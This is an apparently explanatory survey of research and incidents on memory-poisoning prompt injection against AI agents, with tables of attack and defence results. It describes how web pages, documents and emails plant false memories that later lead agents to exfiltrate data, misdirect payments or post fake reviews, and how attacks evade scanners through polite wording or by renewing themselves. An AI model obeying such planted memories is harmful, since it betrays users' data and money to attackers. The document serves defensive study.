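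The document's language made little difference. When documents in 20 other languages contained an English payload, GPT-5.5 still saved 99.5% of the false memories and Sonnet saved 66%. Genuine memories already in the store also had little effect in most cases.

When the models did not save a false memory, they usually answered the user's question and gave no sign of having noticed the payload. The exception was Sonnet, which openly rejected or flagged the request in 42% of behaviour cases and 61% of action cases in tests where it had the memory tool and saved nothing. Ignoring the payload silently protects the memory but leaves the user unaware that the document is hostile, and a colleague may later open it with a different agent.

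### Why the surrounding software matters

The product gives the model a document inside a larger text, which also includes the system prompt, a description of the memory tool, any stored memories and some way of presenting the document. Pulipaka and colleagues reconstructed this text for three providers, partly from leaked system prompts and partly by uploading test files and asking the model what it could see.

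In the GPT-style set-up, the document appears as plain text with no wrapper. The Claude-style set-up encloses it in tags that mark it as a document, and its prompt includes a warning that stored memories may be malicious. The Gemini-style set-up puts the document in a structured record with its file name and type. The researchers ran each provider's model in all three set-ups, using the memory tool and 100 document-goal pairs.

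| Model | GPT-style set-up: written (%) | Claude-style set-up: written (%) | Gemini-style set-up: written (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97 | 3 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77 | 36 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 | 46 | 80 |

GPT-5.5 went from saving nearly everything to saving almost nothing, with no change to the model. Sonnet's write rate more than doubled when it moved from its own set-up to the GPT-style one. Its resistance therefore came only partly from the software around it, because on action goals in the GPT-style set-up it still saved just 56% of the false memories, compared with 94% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Gemini.

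The swap changed the prompt, the memory tool and the document format together, so the result cannot show which of them protected the model. The test also counted only planted memories, not ones that users asked the model to save. A model may use another company's memory tool less often for any purpose, which could explain part of the drop.

A model's published write rate may therefore not apply to an operator's agent built on that model. Changing the system prompt or how the agent displays web pages could raise the write rate sharply, so either change calls for a new test, just as a change of model does.

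### Whether the false memory comes back

The researchers tested whether models retrieved and used false memories separately from whether they saved them. They placed 400 false memories directly in the stores, in the paraphrased form that models produce when saving them, because the attacks alone would have given Sonnet too few action memories to study. Each later session was a conversation of three to six turns for behaviour goals, or a task in a simulated OpenClaw workspace for action goals.

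Half of the later sessions were on a subject related to the false memory. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the six models.

| | Related session (%) | Unrelated session (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour memory retrieved | 90–95 | 3–8 |
| Behaviour memory used, once in the context | 42–85 | 0–6 |
| Action memory retrieved | 94–98 | 13–18 |
| Action memory used, once in the context | 60–89 | 6–17 |

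A false memory about a VPN repair tool is likely to come up when another employee reports a VPN fault, but unlikely to affect the answer to a question about a printer. Models use a related memory because it looks like helpful background, such as a preference or a step in the company's usual process. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted writing action memories but used them in 60% of related sessions when they were already stored.

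This contrast was clearest for data theft. False memories telling an agent to send data to an outside address were among the hardest to plant, but every model acted on them more often than on any other kind of action memory. The rates ranged from 44% for Sonnet to 67% for Gemini across related and unrelated sessions. An instruction to upload a finished file to a particular address looks like ordinary office procedure, and nothing in the later session shows where it came from.

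A model classified whether each session had used the memory. Its labels matched human labels in 97.5% of the action cases that people checked. They matched less closely for behaviour, where the memory's influence on an answer can be subtle, so the action figures are more reliable.

#### How the retrieval method changes the result

The retrieval rates in the table come from a system in which a small language model reads all the memories and picks the relevant ones. The team also tested similarity search on stores of 40 to 60 memories. When the search returned 15 memories, the false behaviour memory was among them in 34–44% of unrelated conversations. When it returned five, that share fell to 3–6%.

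This did not help with action memories. The search returned them in 98–99% of unrelated tasks, even when it returned only five entries. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that requests to an agent resemble operational instructions, whatever the subject. The genuine memories were mostly facts about a user's life, so the false one may have been the closest match to any work task. In a support agent's memory, it would be one of many notes about procedures, and the search might return it less often.

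ChatGPT, as the researchers describe it, places every stored memory in the context, which makes the retrieval rate 100% in every session.

### How the memory writer changes the poison

When a memory writer summarizes a text, it can drop the words that would have made the entry easy to retrieve. In September 2026, Zang, Wang and colleagues tested four existing attacks on four memory systems, including Mem0, in *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents*. When they placed the attack text directly in memory, a later search found it 93.1% of the time. When the memory writer processed the text first, the rate fell to 77.9%.

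Attackers can make a text easier to retrieve by adding words from likely future questions, but doing so reduced the average write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. A test that places poison directly in memory does not capture either effect and can overstate the risk from web pages.

An attacker can recover much of this loss by practising on a copy of the system. Zang and colleagues built an attack that runs a text through all three steps, finds the step that fails most often and revises the text to fix that failure. They tested it on 12 combinations of memory system and agent framework, each with 1,000 genuine memories that included the correct answers. On average, the attack wrote the false information to memory in 76% of cases and changed the agent's behaviour in 73%. Without poisoning, the agents behaved as the attacker wanted only 0.35% of the time.

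Those figures are for an attacker who practised on the same kind of system as the victim's. When the practice systems shared only some components with the victim's, the attack still changed behaviour in 66–69% of cases. The attacker therefore doesn't need to know exactly which agent will read the page.

Zang and colleagues also tested an attack called Sleeper, which appears to be the one from Pulipaka and colleagues. With GPT-5.4, its write rate was 34–44% in ten of the 12 combinations, whereas GPT-5.4 had saved 99.4% of behaviour memories in the earlier study. Zang and colleagues used different goals and memory systems, and delivered the text as one of three results from a tool instead of in an attached document. Delivery through a tool is closer to how an agent receives web search results, so the near-100% rates are a poor estimate for browsing agents.

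### From ChatGPT in 2024 to products in 2026

Attacks on commercial assistants came before these laboratory studies. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in February 2024. In May, according to Learn Prompting's *Hacking ChatGPT's Memory System using Prompt Injection*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger found that injected text could change what ChatGPT remembered. His post *ChatGPT: Hacking Memories with Prompt Injection*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes three ways to inject the text: through connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing. The memory feature was on by default.

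In one demonstration, ChatGPT stored false memories that the user was 102 years old, lived in the Matrix and believed the Earth was flat, and it used them in later conversations. According to TechSpot, OpenAI called this a safety issue rather than a security issue and closed the report.

Rehberger then demonstrated a more serious attack, named SpAIware, in which a planted memory made ChatGPT's macOS app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an attacker, even in new conversations. The victim only had to ask ChatGPT to look at a web link, as Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024) explains. In late 2023, OpenAI had introduced a check that its apps use to determine whether a link or image is safe to display, but the attack worked in the macOS app until OpenAI fixed it in September 2024. OpenAI extended memory to most of its users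 that same month, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024).

The SpAIware attack on the macOS app no longer works. The fix closed the route by which data left the app, but it did not stop web content from creating memories. Techzine reports that Google and other companies also restricted changes to long-term memory after Rehberger's demonstration. Rehberger still demonstrated a memory attack on Google's Gemini in 2025.

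OpenAI also separated browsing from memory by having ChatGPT pass web addresses to a second model, SearchGPT, which could not see the user's memories. The security company Tenable describes a way around this in *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*. Text on a web page could make SearchGPT include instructions in its output, and ChatGPT then followed them and changed the user's memories. An attacker could place this text in a comment on a popular site and wait for someone to ask for a summary of the page. Tenable first contacted OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not deployed a fix when Tenable wrote its advisory.

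The basic problem remained in 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues took 25 attacks per product that had already worked in their laboratory and repeated them on the products' public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. Gemini sometimes said it could not form memories, and sometimes said it had saved one that the researchers could not find.

These results confirm that the laboratory set-ups resembled the real products, but they don't measure how often a web page succeeds in writing a memory. For example, Claude saved all six action memories in its sample, but those six came from the small minority that had succeeded in the laboratory.

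Companies that build their own agents face the same risk. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, showed that a malicious web page could poison the memory of an agent built with Amazon Bedrock Agents. Dash and colleagues list this case among real-world examples of the threat, alongside Microsoft's later findings. A business that uses such a service writes the agent's instructions and chooses its tools. The results of swapping provider set-ups suggest that these choices can affect the write rate as much as the choice of model does.

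## How a poisoned memory affects later tasks

Suppose the support agent has saved a note that recommends the attacker's fake repair tool for VPN faults. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a note has no influence until the system brings it back into the model's context. Several things can happen to it before then.

### What a stored entry has to survive

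| Obstacle | What could happen to the VPN note |
|---|---|
| Deletion | The system discards old entries to make room, and the note goes with them |
| Summarising | A rewrite merges the note with others and drops the name of the fake tool |
| Competition | A search for VPN faults returns genuine notes instead |
| The model's judgement | The model reads the note but ignores or rejects it |

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attacks got past each stage by running 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model. In each case, the agent met hostile content during an ordinary task, then received a new task that gave it a natural reason to consult its memory.

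| Stage reached | Share of all cases (%) |
|---|---|
| Memory contains the poison | 84.2 |
| The agent retrieves it in the later task | 76.1 |
| The model bases a decision on it | 53.7 |
| The whole attack succeeds, with an effect outside the agent | 50.3 |

The largest drop came after retrieval, but models still acted on about seven in ten of the poisoned entries they retrieved. The later task started from the memory as the poisoned session had left it, so the system had no time to delete or rewrite the entry. In ordinary use, the other obstacles should stop more attacks than they did here.

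Models may also judge an entry more strictly when they save it than when they read it back. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that activates when a later question contains a particular trigger word. When a separate memory system saved the entries, the attack changed Claude Opus 4.6's answers in 88% of cases. In the agent Hermes, where the same model also chose what to save, only 20% of the attacks reached memory and 12% succeeded. The two tests used different tasks, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the gap is consistent with the earlier result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which seldom saved harmful action memories but used most of those already in its store.

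### Renewing the poison by reading the page again

The simplest way to limit an agent's memory is a sliding window, which discards the oldest text once the memory reaches a fixed length. An injected instruction normally disappears from such a memory after the agent adds enough new text.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues kept an injected instruction in the agent's window by having it tell the agent to revisit the attacker's page during every task. Each visit adds a fresh copy at the recent end of the window. The team exposed agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash to the page in three rounds of tasks designed to lead them there, then gave them 20 unrelated tasks. Ordinary injections disappeared once the window had filled, but the self-renewing one was still present after every task.

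The renewal works only while the attacker's website is online, so blocking the site's address would stop it. The repeated visits should also stand out in a network log, since they have nothing to do with the tickets. But each visit lets the attacker change the instruction, and a cloaking site could do so while showing people a harmless page.

### How summarising weakens or strengthens an entry

The same study compared three ways of storing what an agent has seen. The attack succeeded about 77% of the time when the agent stored raw history, about 12% when it stored written reflections on its work, and between 3% and 15% when it stored refined lessons.

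Yang, He and colleagues don't regard summarising as a defence, because the attacks that still succeed can turn a hostile instruction into a permanent rule. Summarising still stops enough attacks to matter to an operator choosing between raw logs and summaries. But their payload was long and emphatic, and a summariser is likely to treat such text as noise. Zang and colleagues tuned their attack to the whole memory process and got false information into memory far more often.

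A poisoned entry that survives the first rewrite may also survive later ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues planted a poisoned entry, then ran up to 40 rounds of harmless conversation while the system maintained its memory in one of three ways.

| Maintenance | Attack success after 10 rounds (%) | After 40 rounds (%) | Normal accuracy after 10 rounds (%) | After 40 rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging and summarising entries | 96 | 92 | 93 | 81 |
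| Updating entries with new information | 96 | 95 | 94 | 92 |
| Forgetting less important entries | 95 | 90 | 94 | 86 |

Repeated summarising damaged genuine memories more than it damaged the poisoned entry, which the researchers had designed to stay intact when a model rewrote it. Genuine memories sometimes lost details or merged with others. These results apply only to questions that contain the trigger.

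A summary can also make an entry more dangerous by leaving something out. Chen, Xie and colleagues give the example of a document whose instructions for paying a supplier are valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the account details without the date, the temporary instruction becomes a standing rule, and the payment for a July invoice goes to an obsolete account.

### Competition from other memories

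A poisoned entry in a searchable memory must rank high enough to be retrieved before it can affect a later task. Yang, He and colleagues tested this with a store of 3,000 entries. Their attack planted about 240 copies of the poison, worded to match many different subjects, while ordinary injections planted about 100. When the system retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 of them were malicious.

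The agent reached that point after 300 baited rounds. A support agent that comes across a hostile page once or twice would store far fewer copies, so the result shows what saturation can do but is weak evidence of what a single visit would do.

A single poisoned entry can be enough to affect a later task if it closely matches the question. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' tests, the store held one poisoned entry among 1,000 to 7,000 genuine ones, and the poisoned entry came up first more than 95% of the time when a question contained the trigger. As with PoisonedRAG, the size of the store mattered less than how well the few closest entries matched the question.

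### From one website to another

Memory can carry an instruction from the site where an agent reads it to another site where following it can do damage. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever* with an attack called eTAMP on working copies of a shop, a forum and a classified ads site. In their example, an agent shopping for a games controller accessory views a product page with a planted instruction. Days later, the user asks the agent to research games on the forum, and it posts a five-star review of the seller's product.

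The team built about 280 pairs of tasks, each with the hostile text on one site and the attacker's goal, either a fake review or an unrequested purchase, on another. They tried a plain command, a command posing as an urgent system message, and a command that applied only if the agent ran into trouble. They also tested the last one on a malfunctioning site, where 40% of clicks did nothing, scrolling went the wrong way and typed text came out garbled.

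| Model | Plain command (%) | Fake system message (%) | Command for difficulties, site working (%) | Command for difficulties, site malfunctioning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 32.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8 | 22.3 | 6.4 | 23.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.5 | 14.5 | 6.0 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 4.3 | 5.7 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

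Zou, Dong and colleagues attribute the rise for GPT-5-mini, from 3.6% to 32.5%, to "frustration" that makes an agent easier to manipulate, but their experiment allows simpler explanations. The planted command was for the agent to act if it ran into difficulties, and the malfunctioning site created those difficulties. The agent also averaged 17.7 steps on that site instead of 7.7, which gave it more opportunities to follow the command. To show that difficulties themselves weaken an agent's judgement, the researchers would have had to run the plain command on the malfunctioning site too.

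The two older Qwen models rarely followed the hostile instruction, even though they could read it. When the team asked them to find the planted address in the stored record, they succeeded at least 98.9% of the time.

The researchers placed the poisoned record directly in the model's context before the second task, so the study did not measure retrieval. A real search might well have found the record, because they had matched the tasks by subject. For most of the main results, the researchers also inserted the hostile text into the records themselves. When agents browsed freely in tests, they came across the poisoned page in 59–78% of runs. The memory was always a raw log rather than a summary.

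Even so, the experiment exposes a gap in the common safeguard of letting an agent act only on the website its current task requires. The poisoned memory takes effect during a later task that requires the website the attacker wants to reach, so the safeguard lets the agent act there.

### One poisoned observation in five memory systems

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed poison through all the stages that the eTAMP study did not cover. The researchers, from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Microsoft, built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. Of these, 93 stay within one area, 31 mix areas, and the other 31 repeat the mixed tasks after a long history of harmless conversations.

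Each task is a separate session. The attacker's text appears once, at the end of a tool's output, usually during the first task. Its purpose is to make the agent do something specific in later tasks, such as transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

The researchers ran the sequences on five memory systems. A-MEM stores linked notes, Mem0 stores extracted facts, and Graphiti stores session records and a graph of facts drawn from them. Memora links extracted facts to the sessions they came from. Letta combines searchable memory with a core section that the agent always sees.

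They first used simple attack texts and then improved them with a second model, which revised the texts using a description of the memory system and information on how earlier versions had failed in practice runs. The table gives the results of the improved attacks on the 93 single-area sequences, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent.

| Memory system | Saved (% of runs) | Retrieved (% of later tasks) | Used once retrieved (%) | Attack carried out (% of later tasks) | Attack carried out at least once (% of runs) |
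|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98 | 93 | 47 | 44 | 71 |
| Graphiti | 100 | 31 | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| Letta | 96 | 72 | 64 | 46 | 51 |
| Mem0 | 77 | 72 | 29 | 21 | 40 |
| Memora | 99 | 93 | 32 | 30 | 67 |

Graphiti saved the poison every time but returned it in fewer than a third of later tasks. It had the lowest rate of completed attacks of the five systems, though measuring only how often it saved the poison would have made it look like the most vulnerable.

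Improving the text increased the effect on every system, but in different ways. Mem0's write rate rose from 61% to 77%. For Letta, the use rate changed most, rising from 24% to 64%.

The improved texts also worked better when recalled from memory than when first read. With A-MEM, the agent obeyed them in 19% of the sessions where it first read them and in 44% of later tasks. The other four systems showed the same pattern, but the simple texts worked better when first read on all five. An operator who watches only the session in which the agent reads a hostile page could therefore miss most of the attack.

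The model affected the results as much as the memory system did. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Letta returned the poisoned content in every later task, but the agent carried out the attack in 15% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini, Graphiti returned it in 38% of tasks and the agent acted on it in 0.3%.

#### Persistence and propagation

Poisoned content can reach a later task through the entry that the first session created, which Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues call persistence. It can also arrive through newer entries that carry the same content, which they call propagation.

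In the VPN example, the original note can affect later tasks as long as it stays in memory. The poison spreads if the agent retrieves the note, recommends the fake tool to another employee and saves a new note saying that the tool solved the problem. The second note looks like independent confirmation of the first.

The researchers compared snapshots of memory to identify the entries from the poisoned session. They then classified every later task in which the system retrieved a poisoned entry, again for the improved attacks.

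| Memory system | Original entry only (%) | Newer or rewritten entries only (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 37 | 13 | 50 |
| Graphiti | 63 | 18 | 20 |
| Letta | 46 | 1 | 53 |
| Mem0 | 54 | 4 | 42 |
| Memora | 48 | 12 | 40 |

In A-MEM, Letta and Memora, more than half of the poisoned retrievals included an entry that the first session had not created, so an operator who deleted the original would still have to find these derived entries. This share was 15 to 31 percentage points higher with the researchers' improved attack texts than with the simple ones, probably because an agent that obeys more often also records having obeyed more often.

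The benchmark may understate how much poisoned memories spread in some products. It leaves retrieved memories out of the record that the memory system processes after each session, so an old poisoned memory is not copied just because the agent read it. A system that saves its entire context would copy it.

#### Tasks on other subjects

In the mixed sequences, poison aimed at one area, such as banking, occasionally affected tasks in another, such as travel, in four of the five systems. With A-MEM, the agent carried out the attack in 22% of tasks in the targeted area and 4% of other tasks. With Letta, the figures were 38% and 6%. Graphiti was the only system that showed no effect outside the targeted area.

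Search results explain little of this difference. A-MEM returned the poison in 82% of tasks in the poison's own area and 66% of tasks in other areas. The use rate fell much further, from 27% to 5%, so in other areas the agent usually had the poison in its context but did not act on it. This agrees with Pulipaka and colleagues' finding that models use false memories mainly in related sessions.

*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from a more controlled experiment. The researchers planted a rule that agents should favour one candidate in later rankings. Agents followed the rule 20 to 25 percentage points more often when that candidate suited the user's request than when it did not. Attackers therefore gain most by writing about a subject users will ask about and offering something that plausibly helps.

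#### A memory that already holds other conversations

The sequences described so far began with an empty memory. For the last 31 sequences, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues first filled each memory with about 50 harmless sessions, roughly 500 messages in all. The table compares these runs with runs of the same mixed tasks that began with an empty memory.

| Memory system | Retrieved, empty to filled (% of later tasks) | Attack carried out, empty to filled (% of later tasks) | Attack at least once, empty to filled (% of runs) |
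|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70 → 38 | 8.24 → 4.66 | 47 → 31 |
| Graphiti | 13 → 5 | 2.73 → 1.54 | 25 → 13 |
| Letta | 56 → 8 | 14.29 → 0 | 38 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38 → 19 | 6.43 → 2.58 | 32 → 22 |
| Memora | 74 → 44 | 8.44 → 5.32 | 60 → 45 |

Existing memories barely changed how often the systems saved the poison, but they made the systems much less likely to retrieve it. Letta's attack rate per task fell from the highest of the systems to zero. The researchers suggest that the existing memories affected what Letta promoted to its core section and how it summarised new material.

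Letta's result of zero is encouraging but does not prove that a long-used memory is safe. The researchers tuned their attack texts in practice runs that started with a fresh memory, and an attacker could tune them on a full one. The history was also made up of general conversations with an assistant, so the test does not show how well poisoned entries compete with genuine notes on the same subject.

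The poison also made agents using A-MEM, Graphiti or Mem0 worse at answering questions about the genuine history, even when it did not trigger the attack.

#### Why 5% of tasks can mean 45% of runs

With a filled memory, Memora's agents carried out the attack in 5.32% of later tasks but at least once in 45.16% of runs. Both figures can be right because each run contains many tasks. The 31 sequences average about 22 tasks, and about 21 of those come after the poisoned one. If each later task had an independent 5.32% chance of an attack, the chance of at least one would be

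1 − (1 − 0.0532)²¹ ≈ 0.68

This is well above the 45% the researchers observed. Part of the gap comes from using an average length, because the sequences range from 5 tasks to 60. A sequence with 4 later tasks would have about a 20% chance of an attack, and one with 59 would have about a 96% chance. Applying the formula to each actual length and averaging the results gives about 59%.

The rest of the gap arises because attacks clustered in certain runs. Each sequence ran once for each of four attack goals, for a total of 124 runs and 2,596 later tasks. The percentages correspond to 138 attacks in 56 runs, or about 2.5 per affected run. If the attacks had been independent of one another, they would have reached about 73 runs.

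Some of the attacker's goals were probably easier to achieve than others, and propagation could make a second attack more likely after the first. The researchers do not separate these causes.

If one stolen password is enough to cause the harm, the operator should look at the share of runs. If each attack does little damage, such as biasing a product recommendation, the share of tasks better reflects the total damage.

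### How long the effect lasts

In the mixed *MemoryDojo* sequences that began with an empty memory, attacks became less frequent over time for four of the five systems. For the fifth, Letta, the rate stayed at around 15% of tasks from the first ten sessions after the poisoning through to those beyond the 30th. Only six of the 31 sequences were long enough to provide figures for that last period, so the exact rate of decline is uncertain.

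Wang, Feng and colleagues measured decline over a shorter period in Claude Code. They gave the agent the same final task after zero, two or four unrelated sessions. When the agent had saved the planted rule, the rate at which it followed the rule fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 63% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With each model, nine attacks that had worked with no sessions in between failed after four, while three that had failed with no sessions in between worked after four.

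In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) sent an email assistant one hostile message meant to make it forward the user's private details when a sensitive subject, such as tax or health, came up. They found no steady decline in the attack's success rate over as many as 100 harmless sessions. The table shows the rate after 100 sessions.

| Memory design | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | GPT-5-mini (%) |
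|---|---|---|
| List of saved facts, always in the context | 85 | 15 |
| Mem0 | 80 | 85 |
| Search over past conversations | 85 | 80 |
| Sliding window | 100 | 60 |

The two benchmarks measure different things, which may explain most of the disagreement. *MemoryDojo* counts every later task, whatever its subject. Das and colleagues test a message only when the user raises the subject the attacker wrote it for. They also tuned a separate message for each subject and memory design, over up to 40 rounds of revision. An entry can therefore have no effect for months and still work when the user raises its subject.

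The content of the sessions in between can matter more than their number. When Das and colleagues shuffled the 100 harmless sessions and repeated the test 20 times, the results varied widely for the sliding window and for search over past conversations. With the sliding window, the success rate was 100% in 14 of the 20 repetitions and much lower in the others.

As in a retrieval store, few genuine entries cover a rare fault, so a false note about one could remain the closest match for a long time. An operator who tests memory only the day after poisoning it, or only with unrelated questions, would not learn how long the effect lasts.

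### Attacks inside work that looks normal

Users are unlikely to notice many of these attacks, because the agent also does what they asked. Wang, Feng and colleagues describe an agent that reads an imported note and saves a rule about which company to name in expense summaries. After someone has removed the note, the user asks for a summary, and the agent writes a complete one that names the wrong company as the recipient of the money.

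Tests covered 288 cases on OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When an agent had saved a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59–76% of later tasks. On average, in 56% of the later tasks, the attack succeeded while the agent completed its assignment and showed no odd behaviour, such as repeated failed actions or contradictions.

These figures provide little evidence of how often a web page gets a rule into memory, because the first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a way of working. They do show that closing a ticket successfully is poor evidence that the agent's memory is clean. In the eTAMP experiments too, poisoned memory changed the rate at which agents completed their assigned tasks by no more than about four percentage points while the site was working. Monitoring for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would miss most such attacks, so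 someone has to check the agent's decision, for example by comparing the payee with the original invoice.

### Design choices that prolong or shorten the effect

Keeping raw records prolongs the effect of a poisoned memory, even in a system that also extracts short facts. Memora searches for facts, then adds the full sessions linked to them to the context. In one run that Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues examined, the search returned a harmless fact linked to the poisoned session, so the session's hostile text entered the context.

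Graphiti also keeps the original sessions but returns only facts from its graph. In a banking run, its stored record contained the attacker's exact text, but the facts it gave the agent did not include that text. This helps explain its low attack rates. But the text was still in the store, and a later change to the retrieval settings could expose the agent to it.

A section of memory that the agent always sees makes the outcome more extreme, depending on whether the poison gets into it. In one run, Letta placed a hostile email instruction in its core section after the first session, and the instruction was still at the top of the agent's memory before the twentieth. Poison that doesn't get into that section is much less likely to affect later tasks. When the researchers planted it halfway through the single-area sequences, after the memory had begun to fill, Letta's attack rate fell from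 46% of later tasks to 7%, while Mem0's rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

When an agent saves records of its own actions, the poison can spread, because each instruction it obeys can become a precedent for later tasks. Saving fewer of these records should limit the spread, but the agent would lose some of the learning that operators want memory for. No study here tested saving fewer records on its own.

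Memory systems that recall genuine history better can also retrieve more poison. Of the five systems tested with a filled memory, A-MEM and Memora answered the most questions about the genuine history correctly (77% and 75%) and also retrieved poison most often. But better recall does not always come with more poison. Graphiti answered 70% of the questions correctly and retrieved poison in only 5% of later tasks, while Mem0 answered 64% correctly and retrieved it in 19%.

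The evidence doesn't support a reliable ranking of memory products. Chen, Xie and colleagues found that replacing OpenClaw's own memory with Mem0 reduced the rate of completed attacks by 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model. In Hermes, with the model MiniMax-M3, switching to Mem0 raised the rate from 35% to 49%. A change of memory system therefore needs a new test, just as a change of model or prompt does.

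## Controlling what an agent may remember and act on

An operator can control an agent's memory before the memory writer saves an entry, while it saves the entry, or when the agent is about to use it. Early controls keep poison out of the store, but they have to judge a text before anyone knows what the agent will use it for. Later controls can take the task into account, but many need a record of where the entry came from.

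### Instructions not to save web content

The cheapest control is a rule in the prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on models that save memories with a tool:

- plain rules in the system prompt against forming memories from injected outside content
- optimised rules, which an automatic method called GEPA rewrote repeatedly to resist evasive attacks
- spotlighting, which encloses outside content in tags that mark it as untrusted and adds a strict reminder to save nothing from inside them
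- plain rules and spotlighting together

The researchers tested each version against their original attack and then against an adapted one. To adapt the attack, they repeated their search for an effective payload, this time with access to the defended prompt. The table shows the share of false memories about the user that each model saved under the original attack, then under the adapted one.

| Model | Plain rules (%) | Optimised rules (%) | Spotlighting (%) | Plain rules and spotlighting (%) |
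|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.8 → 93.2 | 0.0 → 2.6 | 69.6 → 84.0 | 16.0 → 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94.6 → 90.4 | 1.2 → 15.2 | 4.6 → 4.8 | 1.8 → 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.0 → 6.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 86.6 → 98.8 | 6.2 → 64.6 | 4.8 → 3.2 | 3.4 → 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 89.4 → 96.6 | 0.4 → 25.2 | 78.8 → 67.4 | 68.2 → 56.4 |

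Kimi K2.6 saved 95% of these memories without a defence. Optimised rules cut that to 6.2%, but the adapted attack brought it back up to 64.6%. An operator who tested only the original attack would have thought the problem nearly solved. Spotlighting held up much better on Kimi. On DeepSeek, spotlighting did little, and the optimised rules were the better choice even after the attack had adapted to them. (The paper's text gives DeepSeek's adapted figure as 21.8% instead of 25.2%.)

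Gemini 3.1 Pro saved 89% of the memories without a defence, but none when plain rules were used as the defence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved none under the other three defences. These results are encouraging, but they come from one method of searching for payloads, which sometimes produced an adapted attack weaker than the original. A different search might find a payload that works.

With plain or optimised rules, all the models still saved memories when a user directly asked them to. That check doesn't cover notes that a support agent saves from a useful page without being asked. Spotlighting forbids such notes, so an agent that obeyed it would save nothing from the manufacturer's manual either.

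The table also applies only to agents that save their own memories. If a separate program extracts memories after the conversation, the rules in the agent's prompt don't apply to that program, so it needs its own.

### Scanning documents

An operator can have another model read each document before the agent does and remove anything that looks like an attack. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the best scanner, based on Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 at locating the planted text. The researchers also trained small classifiers on the models' internal activations. These classifiers reached an AUROC above 0.95 with as few as 125 training documents, but an operator who uses a model through a company's interface usually can't see its activations.

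Those payloads contained, in effect, a request for the assistant to save something. Scanners do much worse on text without such a request. Dash and colleagues ran four existing prompt injection defences on MPBench, their set of memory attacks, and adapted three of the defences to memory poisoning.

| Defence | Attacks caught (%) | False alarms (%) | Caught after adaptation (%) | False alarms after adaptation (%) |
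|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38 | 0.3 | 48 | 5 |
| DataFilter | 23 | 53 | – | – |
| CommandSans | 52 | 45 | 61 | 9 |
| PromptArmor | 68 | 1 | 62 | 3 |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, offered the best balance but still missed about a third of the attacks. Adapting it made it slightly worse. Retraining PIGuard raised its detection of ordinary-looking falsehoods from 18% to 47% but lowered its detection of recognisable commands from 52% to 48%.

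Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, show that an attack's wording can strongly affect whether a defense catches it. They wrote each of their 16 email and calendar attacks in a blunt style and a polite one. In one example, the blunt version orders the agent to copy an outside address on all client emails, while the polite version introduces the address's owner as a new colleague who keeps records and would like to be included. PromptArmor caught 85% of the blunt attacks and 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter caught no attacks in either style.

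Wang, Chen and colleagues report that their attack still works against paraphrasing and against perplexity filtering, which looks for unnatural text.

### No memory after reading the web

A stricter rule ignores wording and blocks all writes to an agent's memory for the rest of the session once the agent has opened a web page. This stops false claims as reliably as commands, and it doesn't require a model to recognise either.

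Das and colleagues tested four memory defences based on simple security principles, including keeping untrusted content out of memory and blocking outgoing messages after the agent has read such content. They tuned their hostile emails to each defence. Attack success rates fell from as high as 100% to between 0% and 5% in most configurations. The most restrictive defence, which comes with a security proof, stopped all the attacks.

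These restrictions have little effect on an assistant that rarely needs outside information, but Das and colleagues found that they could be too restrictive for tasks that need the blocked abilities. The support agent searches the web for most tickets, so it would hardly ever learn anything. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, rejects session-wide marking because one web excerpt would make the whole session's memory unusable.

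The rule also has to cover every place the agent can leave text. If the agent puts the attacker's claim in a report and a later session opens the file, the claim has bypassed the memory tool. An employee could also paste the agent's answer into a new ticket, where it would look like the employee's own words.

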